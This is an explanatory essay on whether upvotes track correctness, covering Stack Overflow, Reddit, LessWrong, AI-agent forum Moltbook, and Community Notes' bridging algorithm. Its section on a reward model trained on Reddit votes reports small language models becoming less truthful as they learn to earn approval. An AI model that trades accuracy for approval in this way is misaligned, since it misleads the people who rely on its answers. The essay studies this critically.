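Programmers use Git to save successive versions of their code, known as commits. Suppose someone accidentally loses a commit and asks how to recover it. One answer reads, in full, "Use the reflog." This is correct, because the reflog is Git's log of recent commits and includes the lost one, but a beginner won't know what to do with it. Another answer gives four clear steps: open the log, find the commit, copy its identifier, and reset the project to it with the "--hard" option. The last step restores the commit but also erases any edits the reader has made since last saving a commit. Creating a new branch from the lost commit would have been safe.

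The table shows how 100 honest readers might vote. Forty vote on whether an answer is correct. All of them upvote the short answer, but 24 spot the danger in the long one and downvote it, while the other 16 upvote it. Another 40 vote on whether the answer worked for them. Only eight manage to use the short answer, and the rest don't vote on it. The long answer works for 36, and the other four lose their edits. The last 20 vote on the explanation. They all like the long answer, and ten of them downvote the short one.

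| What the voters judge | Number of voters | Short, correct answer | Clear answer with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is right | 40 | +40 | −8 |
| Whether it worked for them | 40 | +8 | +32 |
| Whether it is well explained | 20 | −10 | +20 |
| Vote score | 100 | 38 | 44 |

The harmful answer ranks first, although most of the 40 people judging correctness saw what was wrong with it. At least 28 of them would have had to see the problem for the answer to fall behind.

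Someone may even upvote a comment they know is false. Suppose a student asks whether an unbroken curve must have a tangent somewhere, and someone comments that it must, because any such curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians believed something close to this until 1872, when Karl Weierstrass presented an unbroken curve with no tangent at any point. An expert may upvote the comment because it states a tempting idea clearly and gives others something to refute, but a student who takes the top comment as the answer will be misled.

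Votes for usefulness or clear writing can still carry information about correctness. Someone who upvotes a comment because it worked for them has tested it, and that test may be the best evidence on the page. People who understand a subject may also explain it better, so votes for clear writing may help correct comments. These votes do harm when the wrong comment is more useful or better written, as with insecure Java code that makes an error message disappear.

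### What sites tell voters

Few sites ask voters to judge whether a post is correct. Stack Overflow and MathOverflow run on the same software, where the label on an answer's up arrow describes the answer as useful. The label on a question's up arrow also mentions research effort and clarity. *Reputation and Voting*, a help page for Stack Overflow's company product, Stack Internal, also recommends upvoting as a way to thank an author. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 reputation points and a downvote takes away 2, so one upvote makes up for five downvotes.

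Reddit's etiquette guide asks people to upvote whatever contributes to the conversation, and not to downvote a post just because they dislike it. By contrast, Hacker News founder Paul Graham wrote in 2008 that it was fine to use the arrows to express agreement. If readers followed this guidance, an unpopular but relevant comment would keep its score on Reddit but might lose it on Hacker News. Many readers have probably never seen the guidance, and in political threads some vote for their own side.

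LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, separates two of the things a vote can mean. After a trial on selected threads, its developers added a second vote to all new comment threads in June 2022. Readers use the first vote to show how much they like a comment overall and the second to show how much they agree with it, regardless of its quality. Only the first vote affects the order of comments and the author's karma, the site's reputation score.

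The developers reasoned that, with a single vote, readers who upvoted a thoughtful comment they doubted seemed to be vouching for its claims. Readers who upvoted a comment because they agreed with it also raised the author's standing, even if the author had only repeated a common view. Two votes let readers reward a comment and endorse its claims separately.

LessWrong has kept the system, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares much of its software, adopted it too. A comment can now have a high approval score and a negative agreement score, which means people valued it but thought it mistaken. If the 40 people judging correctness in the Git thread used only the agreement vote, the short answer would have 40 agreement points and the long one −8, but their approval scores would be −2 and 52. The order would track correctness no better than before, and the harmful answer's lead would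 grow from 6 points to 54. Readers would be better informed only if they looked at the agreement scores.

A separate agreement vote doesn't measure correctness either, because it makes voters' meaning clearer without making them more competent or independent. Readers may also find it easier to agree with a comment they enjoyed. There seems to be no published test of whether agreement tracks correctness better than approval does. Experts could test this by judging the correctness of comments on factual questions without seeing either score.

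### What wins votes on Stack Overflow

Mondal, Rahman and Roy (2023), in *Do Subjectivity and Objectivity Always Agree?*, compared votes on Stack Overflow with whether askers had received a working solution. They report that about 18 per cent of accepted answers did not have the highest score. The figure in *ColdRoute*, which covered eight sites, was about 30 per cent. The studies may differ in how they treat ties and threads with only one answer, where an accepted answer always has the highest score. Neither figure shows whether the askers or the voters judged better.

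Mondal and colleagues also report that about half of the questions with working solutions had more downvotes than upvotes. This can't be true of the whole site, where most questions have a score of zero or more, so it probably describes a sample with many unpopular questions. A question's score is a poor measure of correctness, since a question usually asserts nothing. Users mostly downvote questions that are poorly researched, unclear or unhelpful, and such questions can still get good answers. These downvotes are usually meant for the question's author, whereas downvotes on answers warn other readers.

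Votes and acceptance might also depend on who wrote the answer. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) examined whether askers favour answers by men. They guessed each answerer's gender from the username and country, as an asker might, and kept questions that both a man and a woman had answered. They then had language models rank the answers without seeing who wrote them.

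Askers accepted a man's answer when the model preferred a woman's about as often as they did the reverse, which is not what we would expect if they favoured men. With the model that agreed best with human judges, each case made up about 15 per cent of questions, and the difference was at most 1.7 percentage points for any of the five models. The average man's answers had slightly higher vote scores than the average woman's (2.04 against 1.69). The study doesn't establish why, but men may answer questions that more people read.

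To check the models, Amendola and colleagues paid information technology workers to choose the better of two answers from the text alone. On 184 questions, the workers chose the accepted answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also only read the answers, while the asker could have tried both. The mismatches in the other 34 per cent of cases may therefore be the workers' mistakes as often as the askers', and some of the questions probably had two good answers.

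Answer length predicted the asker's choice better than the author's gender did. The accepted answer was the longest 63 per cent of the time, compared with a little under 50 per cent expected by chance, given an average of 2.2 answers per thread. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754. Askers who choose longer answers are not necessarily careless, since a long answer may cover more cases or explain itself better, but their preference puts correct one-line answers at a disadvantage. The answer by the author with the higher reputation was accepted 56 per cent of the time.

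*The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* tested presentation more directly. On a simulated Stack Overflow page, 91 people rated code that varied in its comments, position and score. They found code with comments more helpful than code without, and novices preferred a single block of comments to comments scattered through the lines. Position and score had no significant effect. This doesn't contradict the evidence of position bias on real sites, where readers can stop before the lower answers, because the participants had to rate what they saw. Comments help readers understand code but don't make it correct, so wrong code with good comments could be rated above correct code with none.

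### Criteria that nobody can write down

Some of what earns votes is hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict people's choices in seven fields, including votes on Stack Overflow and Math Stack Exchange answers and prizes for short stories. They compared three kinds of predictor. The first used only programs, which might check whether code compiles or count the words. The second added plain-English criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and people's choices.

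If voters followed criteria that someone could state, the second predictor should do as well as the third. It came fairly close in mathematics and coding, capturing at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference overall. On individual tasks, it fell short by 8 to 26 per cent in mathematics and 8 to 28 per cent in coding. Across fields, the shortfall was larger for community votes than for decisions by editors, examiners or prize juries, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. It was also larger when the work was novel, surprising or clearly written.

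These figures suggest that a site can't make votes mean one thing just by writing better instructions, because voters respond to qualities that nobody has managed to describe. The figures don't separate correctness from the other qualities voters reward, because word count is easy to check but doesn't indicate whether an answer is true, while a mathematician's sense that a proof is sound may be hard to put into words.

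### Clear and confident writing

Reddit has far more votes to study than any technical site. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) analysed 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits (Reddit's communities) between May and September 2020. They counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They compared these posts with low-scoring ones from the same subreddit and day, by users with similar records, to estimate how each feature of the writing changed the odds of a high score.

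The table applies their estimates to a post that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a high score. Each row changes one feature by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical post and one that ranks in the top sixth on that feature.

| Change in the post | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32% |
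| Easier to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| More hostile | 0.95 | 24% |
| More hedging ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24% |
| More of its sentences are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Hedging lowers a comment's votes slightly, which works against accuracy because an accurate comment is hedged when the evidence is mixed. Readability is a more mixed signal because the formula Goyal and colleagues used favors short sentences and words with few syllables, so a long technical term lowers a post's readability score even when it is precise. Easy writing helped new users even more than established ones, perhaps because readers had nothing else to judge them by.

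Goyal and colleagues treat a post's score as a sign of approval, and they did not measure whether posts were true. They call their estimates causal, assuming that posts with similar authors, times and communities differ only by chance in everything else that matters. That is doubtful for readability, since someone who thinks clearly may both write more simply and have better things to say. The study covers only the posts that start threads, not the comments beneath them. It uses the 100 subreddits that gave the most "gold", a paid award, and few of them were places to get technical answers. The results are a reasonable guide to what Reddit users enjoy, but it is still unknown whether hedged answers lose votes on Stack Overflow.

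### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied how readers treat errors in well-written answers. They took 517 Stack Overflow questions, popular and obscure, old and new, and gave each one to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared the replies sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers, and found that 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77 per cent were wordy.

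Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They generally preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct, but they chose ChatGPT's 35 per cent of the time and missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39 per cent of the time. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had preferred wrong answers, the programmers mentioned how thorough and well phrased those answers were.

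The model is long out of date, and current ones make far fewer such mistakes. The findings about readers are probably less dated, though the percentages are rough because there were only 12 participants. The participants were programmers reading about programming, and they still took completeness and polish as signs of quality. A reader who catches an error 61 per cent of the time is accurate enough for Condorcet's theorem, but the theorem also assumes that readers err independently, which is unlikely when the same confident, orderly prose reassures all of them. Even readers who notice an error may upvote the answer because it taught them something.

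Kabir and colleagues attribute Stack Overflow's ban on answers written by ChatGPT to the number of misleading errors in them. The site would have had less need for a ban if votes had reliably pushed wrong answers down.

### Training a model to earn upvotes

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a program that scores text so that another model can learn to write text that scores well. Training a reward model takes many examples of what people like, and Reddit has millions. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained one on about 400,000 Reddit comments. They counted a comment as a success if it scored at least 40 per cent as high as the comment it replied to.

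This rule is unreliable for comments with few votes. Every Reddit comment starts with one point, so a reply with no votes counts as a success if the comment above it has two. Even so, the reward model correctly classified 71 per cent of comments it had not seen before. A version that also had the subreddit's name and the posting time did slightly better, so a comment's score depends partly on where and when it was posted.

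Scott and Roberts then used the reward model to train six small language models, once on ordinary chat conversations and once on Reddit conversations. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before training | After training on ordinary chat | After training on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
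| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after training on ordinary chat that didn't come from Reddit, so the cause must be the reward model or the training process itself. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the models had not simply forgotten what they knew. Scott and Roberts conclude that earning votes across many communities usually means giving up some accuracy.

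According to the paper, truthfulness fell in every condition, but its own figures show that the three Pythia models improved when they trained on Reddit conversations. Two of these, one about 14 times the size of the other, finished with almost identical scores, which may mean that the training changed how they answered in some way unrelated to truth. The experiment also didn't include a reward model trained on something other than votes, so we can't tell whether Reddit's votes in particular reduce truthfulness or whether any reward for sounding good in conversation would do the same to models this small.

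### Search that starts from the top comments

Reddit Answers, a search tool Reddit launched in December 2024, finds posts and comments related to a user's question and combines them into one written reply with short quotations. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, took 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice and support communities and submitted each one to the tool three times. They collected the full threads behind the 30,000 replies, about 14.7 million comments, to see which comments the tool had chosen.

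It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the post rather than to another comment. Herding and position bias already help decide which comments become prominent, so favouring those comments compounds both effects. Someone who reads the thread can at least see the scores and the objections. A correction on Reddit is usually a reply to the mistaken comment, so favouring direct replies to the post will tend to include the mistake and leave out the correction.

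The tool also preferred formal, directive comments to personal accounts, and its replies used far fewer first-person phrases than the comments it drew on. This can make a claim look better supported than it is. Readers can see that "This cleared up my rash in a week" is weak evidence, but a recommendation based on it doesn't look weak. The audit shows which comments the tool passes on, but not how many of them are wrong, because it didn't check whether the replies were true. Only two of the 20 communities were about technology.

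### Votes without readers

Moltbook, a social network launched in early 2026, has communities, votes and karma like Reddit's, but its users are AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million of its comments over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. Of these comments, 97.3 per cent had no upvotes, and only 1,084 had a downvote.

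Most comments on Stack Overflow answers also have no votes, so a high share of zeros isn't unusual. Even where votes exist on Moltbook, there is little sign that they express an opinion. Upvotes were almost unrelated to a post's length (a correlation of 0.06) or to whether it contained a link. They correlated more with the number of comments (0.32), probably because visible posts attract both. Length and links are crude measures of quality, so these figures show only a weak relationship between votes and content. The five agents with the most karma had written about 10 posts each on average and held 551,000 points between them, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that the points came from outside the normal voting.

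The agents' instructions explain much of the lack of upvoting. Every 30 minutes, each agent fetches and follows a checklist from Moltbook. The checklist had steps for reading the feed and commenting, and half of all first comments arrived within about a minute. Upvoting appeared only as general advice in a separate file, and the agents mostly ignored it. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents to upvote everything they genuinely enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the rise for comments as evidence that agents follow the checklist. This evidence is weak, because there are only four days of data after the change and the two figures moved in opposite directions.

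## Votes on contested political claims

People on technical sites upvote comments for being useful or well written as well as for being right. In politics, they also have reason to vote by whether a comment helps or harms the side they support. This factional voting can happen on any topic, and programmers have their own camps, but several features of political claims make it more likely.

Many contested political claims mix fact with value. "The government's border policy has failed" depends on what happened at the border and on what the policy should have achieved, and a downvote may reject either part. Few readers can test the factual part, so they rely on newspapers and experts they trust, and the two sides often trust different ones. A reader who is wrong about, say, the national crime rate also usually loses nothing by it, whereas a programmer who pastes in bad code may lose an afternoon.

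Party loyalty also affects votes, since upvoting an awkward truth about one's own party slightly helps the other party. Reddit keeps votes anonymous, so people can't use them to prove their loyalty to friends. But an upvote still moves the comment up the page, and some people may enjoy supporting their side even when nobody sees it.

### A forum with a 70 per cent majority

Suppose 100 people vote on every comment in a political thread, and 70 of them belong to one side. The same proportion of voters on each side judge whether each comment is true, and they get it right 80 per cent of the time. The rest upvote anything that favours their side and downvote anything that favours the other.

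If a share j of the voters judge, a true comment that favours the minority gets an average score of

100 × [ 0.6j − 0.4(1 − j) ] = 100 × (j − 0.4)

The 0.6 is the margin by which the judging voters favour a true comment (80 per cent for, 20 against). The 0.4 is the majority's lead over the minority (70 per cent to 30). The same reasoning gives the scores of the other kinds of comment.

| Comment | Score if 20 of 100 judge | If 40 judge | If 60 judge |
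|---|---|---|---|
| True, favours the majority | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| False, favours the majority | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| True, favours the minority | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| False, favours the minority | −44 | −48 | −52 |

Even with only 20 people judging, the votes rank true comments above false ones that favour the same side. They put three of the four pairs of a true and a false comment in the right order, which gives a tracking share of 0.75. The pair they get wrong is the true comment that the majority dislikes and the false one that it likes. That pair may be the only one that matters to a reader who wants to know which side is right.

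The order comes right once more than 40 of the 100 voters judge. In general, the share needed is

(2s − 1) / [ (2s − 1) + (2c − 1) ]

where s is the majority's share of the forum and c is the accuracy of the people who judge. With a 90 per cent majority, 57 per cent of voters would have to judge. With a 70 per cent majority and judges who are right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 67 per cent. More voters of the same kind don't help, because 10,000 of them would make every score 100 times larger and leave the order unchanged. In an evenly split forum, the factional votes cancel out, and even a few people who judge can decide the order.

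### How much people vote by side

Sites like Reddit don't publish who voted for what, so it is hard to find out how large numbers of real voters judge comments. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) instead surveyed active members of political subreddits, with a final sample of 439 responses from 58 people. The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their view seem even rarer. For topics such as abortion rights and military spending, participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated whether most of the subreddit shared it. They then rated how likely they were to upvote somebody else's comment expressing that view.

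Participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0 per cent of the views they held and thought popular in the subreddit, and 65.4 per cent of those they held and thought unpopular. These figures suggest that some people withhold upvotes from their own side when they expect to be outnumbered, but they don't show how people vote on opinions they reject. If members upvoted only views they held, at these rates, a forum split 70 to 30 would produce upvotes split about 75 to 25.

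That distortion is modest and may not be real. Zhao and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the gap was not statistically significant once they allowed for differences between participants and subreddits (p = 0.07). The participants were also predicting how they would treat an imaginary comment. The effect on commenting was larger and clearer. Participants were likely to post only 28 per cent of the views they thought unpopular, compared with about half of those they thought popular. Many minority opinions therefore get no upvotes because they are never posted.

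A forum can also give a wrong impression of the people it seems to represent. In 2024, 66 per cent of resident doctors in England who voted on a government pay deal accepted it. Blenkinsop (2025), in *R/DoctorsUK (Sampling Bias in Action)*, read the four most discussed posts about the deal on a subreddit for British doctors. Of the 230 comments that clearly stated how the writer was voting, 60 (26 per cent) were for accepting. Blenkinsop counted comments, not upvotes, and a vote on a pay deal expresses a preference, which can't be correct or incorrect.

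Blenkinsop also recorded the three highest-voted comments on each post. Of these twelve comments, seven were for rejecting the deal, one was for accepting it and four were unclear. The top comments were at least as one-sided as the rest, but twelve are too few to show that votes made the imbalance worse. The imbalance could also have causes other than voting. The forum serves the whole United Kingdom while the ballot covered only England, nobody checks that members are doctors, and people who are angry about a deal probably write more about it than people who are content.

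More direct evidence of factional voting comes from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, mapped how contributors had rated each other between July 2021 and February 2022 and found two large, separate clusters. Earlier research that they cite found that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful. Differences in quality can't easily explain this pattern, because if one side wrote worse notes, both sides should have marked them down.

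### Do partisans misjudge, or just vote for their side?

Some factional voters may downvote an unwelcome claim even though they know it is true. Others may sincerely think it is false because their politics affect how they weigh evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A common test for it uses a table of made-up results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example about gun control.

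| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The shares in the last column, which participants have to work out for themselves, suggest that gun control reduces crime, but a hasty reader sees that 223 is more than 107 and concludes the opposite. Supporters of gun control have a reason to check that first impression, whereas opponents may be happy to accept it. According to an influential theory, people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively in this way, so they end up the most divided. If that were true, a forum of highly educated voters would be no less prone to this bias than any other.

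Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. But participants who were better with numbers were more accurate whichever side the result favoured, which contradicts the theory. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* mentions an earlier replication that also did not find that numerical skill makes the bias worse.

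*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people favour evidence that suits them. Its participants judged two fictitious studies. The more numerate ones were better at telling the studies apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether they were any less biased towards their own side. Together, these results suggest that skill helps voters but doesn't stop them favouring their own side. A voter's competence may be above one half, as Condorcet's theorem requires, on claims that suit their side and below it on claims that don't.

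Some of the gap between the parties may not reflect real belief. In *Do you really believe that?*, participants stated their attitudes to political claims and then gave estimates with a financial incentive for accuracy. About 15 per cent of Republicans strongly rejected the claim that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30 per cent of Democrats strongly rejected a claim about race and local crime rates. These extreme groups did not appear in the paid estimates. An upvote is more like a stated attitude than a paid estimate, so votes may exaggerate the difference between the two sides' beliefs.

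### True and false news on Reddit

In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) found that true political news scored much higher than false news. They collected posts from 2016 to 2018 that linked to an outside page and had a reply linking to a political fact-check by PolitiFact, Snopes or the *Washington Post*. Posts fact-checked as true had an average score of 3,510, compared with 1,770 for those fact-checked as false. If most people voted along partisan lines, the gap should have been small. Earlier research on Twitter, by contrast, had found that false stories spread further than true ones.

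The way posts entered the sample could explain much of the difference. A post counted only if somebody replied with a fact-check, so claims that were obviously true or obviously false are mostly missing. Fact-checks confirming a post also came later, after a median of 117 minutes compared with 64 for those refuting one. True posts may therefore have needed to stay active longer to be included, which would favour popular ones. Bond and Garrett found no clear gap in comments between true and false posts in other threads about the same news links where nobody had posted a fact-check. True posts averaged 61 comments and false ones 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

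Pooling posts from more than 2,000 subreddits of very different sizes is another problem. On r/conspiracy, 62 per cent of the threads linked to stories rated false. Subreddits that share more false stories may also have fewer voters, which would lower the average score of false posts.

The fact-checks themselves may have affected the votes. Comments on false posts came faster and faster until somebody posted a fact-check, then dropped off more quickly than on true posts. It would be encouraging if readers were responding to the evidence, but Bond and Garrett could not see when people voted, and a discussion may slow down for other reasons. The study is weak evidence that votes track correctness in politics, but it counts against the idea that false stories always get more votes than true ones.

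On Stack Exchange, votes on the politics site matched a language model's ratings about as closely as votes on several technical sites did, so these data also don't show a simple contrast between political and technical sites.

### Panels of ordinary people

Another way to test whether political claims are too hard for crowds is to remove the other problems with voting. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans online. Each rated the accuracy of 20 articles, chosen at random from a set of 207, after reading only the headline and the opening. Facebook supplied the articles, many of which its systems had flagged as possibly misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

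The three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49 per cent of the articles, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.62 (0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others). Groups of 22 ordinary people, with equal numbers from each party, reached a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average when they could see who had published the article. The groups matched the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on the rest.

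Allen and colleagues also calculated how often a balanced group of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true. The group would do so 86 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent when the publisher's name was hidden. On articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the figure was at least 90 per cent. The tracking share is calculated the same way, but it compares comments within a thread rather than articles across the whole set.

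Researchers chose the members of such groups, balanced them by party, gave them articles at random and asked them about accuracy, whereas voters on a comment page choose what to vote on and may be judging something other than accuracy. Allen and colleagues warn that systems where participants choose what to rate could be more open to coordinated attacks. Their results suggest that ordinary people know enough to judge many political claims, and that the problems with political votes come largely from who votes and why.

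Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable result. They compared 12,883 ratings of 135 popular news stories by ordinary people with fact-checkers' ratings of the same stories. *A Modest Ox* (2021), a separate article by two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker, gives the main figures. Crowds that decided by the most common answer matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63 per cent of the time, even when balanced by ideology. A single fact-checker agreed with the others 72.8 per cent of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge only reached 64 per cent, and the best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68 per cent.

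| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sources | Popular stories from low-quality sources |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | At most 72 hours |
| What ordinary people read | Headline and opening | Whole article |
| Compared with fact-checkers | About as good | Clearly worse |

Sanderson and Tucker think these differences in design may explain the results. In unpublished work, their group found that people are better at judging stories from mainstream sources than stories from low-quality ones. Most people vote on a news thread within hours, before anyone has checked the facts, so the conditions in the study by Godel and colleagues are closer to those on Reddit. In *In Crowd Veritas*, a thesis based on several large experiments, Soprano (2023) also found that ordinary people's judgements often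 match those of experts but vary with timing and experience.

### Groups from one party

*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola that tested whether people become less accurate when they hear only from their own side. One question asked for the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States, which Democrats tend to underestimate and Republicans to overestimate. Democrats and Republicans worked in separate groups, 16 for each party. In 12 of each party's groups, people saw the average of other members' estimates before answering again, and the other four groups were controls. All participants earned more for accurate answers.

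*Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, from George Washington University, reports that even one-party groups became more accurate after exchanging estimates, and that the parties moved closer together.

A group's average guess can become more accurate when the people who are most wrong change their minds the most. Suppose the true number is 6 and three people guess 4, 6 and 14, an average of 8. If they all move halfway towards the average, the new guesses are 6, 7 and 11, and the average is still 8. If only the person who guessed 14 moves halfway, the average falls to 7.

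A Reddit thread lacks much of what made this work. Participants gave numbers, saw a summary of what others thought and had a financial reason to be right, while Reddit voters can only approve or disapprove. Becker cautioned, according to George Washington University, that the result may not hold for people who want to stir up controversy. More informative votes might help on their own. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people judged news stories and exchanged either yes-or-no answers or estimates of the probability that each story was true. Exchanging probabilities made them more accurate and narrowed the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

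### How bridging works

Community Notes now tries to correct for factional voting. Under its original rule, X showed a note beneath a post if at least 84 per cent of raters had marked it helpful, so one side could get its notes shown by supplying enough of the raters. In February 2022 the company replaced this rule with a form of bridging, which gives more weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other.

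The method begins with a large grid that has a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because people rate only a few notes. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. As Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain, the model then predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

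Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint. The model estimates the viewpoints from the ratings alone, without data on party support, by placing people who rate alike near each other on a scale from negative to positive. The product f_u × f_n raises the prediction when the two viewpoints have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

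A computer searches for the numbers that best predict the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on leniency and helpfulness as on the viewpoints, so the model explains patterns by viewpoint where possible. Only approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain raises a note's helpfulness. X shows the note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Nine left-wing raters and one right-wing rater assess a first note, and five from each side assess a second.

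| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | Helpfulness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Second note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.60 |

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, and f_n is then −0.5. For the second note, both sides average 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.6. The old rule would have shown only the first note, and the new one shows only the second. (The calculation leaves out the penalties, which lower both values without moving either across 0.40.)

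If raters' viewpoints are −1 and +1, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, so each side counts equally, however many raters it has. In the forum with the 70 per cent majority, suppose again that 20 of 100 people judge. The true comment that favours the minority gets upvotes from 16 per cent of the majority and 96 per cent of the minority, an average of 56 per cent. The false comment that favours the majority gets upvotes from 84 per cent of the majority and 4 per cent of the minority, an average of 44 per cent. Bridging ranks the true comment higher, although its vote score is 40 points lower.

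But 56 per cent corresponds to a helpfulness of only 0.36, so Community Notes would show neither comment. The true comment would pass only if at least a third of the voters judged.

### Accuracy, coverage and stability

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months of notes before the change with the seven months after it. Raters' viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. Negative ratings rose from 32 to 39 per cent of interactions between contributors, but they followed the division between the camps less closely. X had told contributors about the new rule, so some may have begun to rate differently. The same pattern appeared among contributors active in both periods, but other changes on the platform may have contributed.

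It is less certain that the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, and the later notes averaged higher (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Bertani and colleagues cite other research suggesting that community notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checks. Notes that refer to unbiased sources also get better ratings, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*.

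The drawback is that most notes never appear. X displayed 10 per cent of the 437,396 notes that Chuai and colleagues studied, which were written between late 2022 and mid-2024. According to earlier research that Bertani and colleagues cite, displayed notes appeared 26 hours after the post on average. A post's reposts have a half-life of about six hours, so about 95 per cent of them have happened by the time a typical note appears.

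Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how often posts that readers doubted received community notes. In early 2026, they collected requests from X users asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Of the 29,294 posts users asked about, 15.6 per cent had at least one community note and 3.3 per cent had one displayed. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent to be true. Its verdicts can be wrong, but another AI system agreed with about four in five of a sample of them.

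Community Notes can do little for readers who doubt a true post. Contributors can write that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent these notes from appearing under the post. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is true, unchecked or disputed between the two sides.

Notes that X displays can later disappear, because the model recalculates their helpfulness as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes did so. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely.

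To find out why some notes later vanished, Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note first appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39 per cent once a note appeared. Raters with voting records similar to the note author's became more favourable, and raters with opposing records became more hostile. The change was larger for notes that later vanished. When the researchers reran the model without the hostile raters, the helpfulness of the vanished notes rose the most.

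They conclude that partisan or organised voting, rather than poor quality, removes many notes. This is plausible, because opposing raters also marked down notes that cited high-quality sources. But the rerun of the model is weak support, because removing a note's most negative ratings raises its score, and raises it most where those ratings were most negative, whether or not they were justified. To settle the question, fact-checkers would need to assess a sample of vanished and surviving notes without knowing which had vanished.

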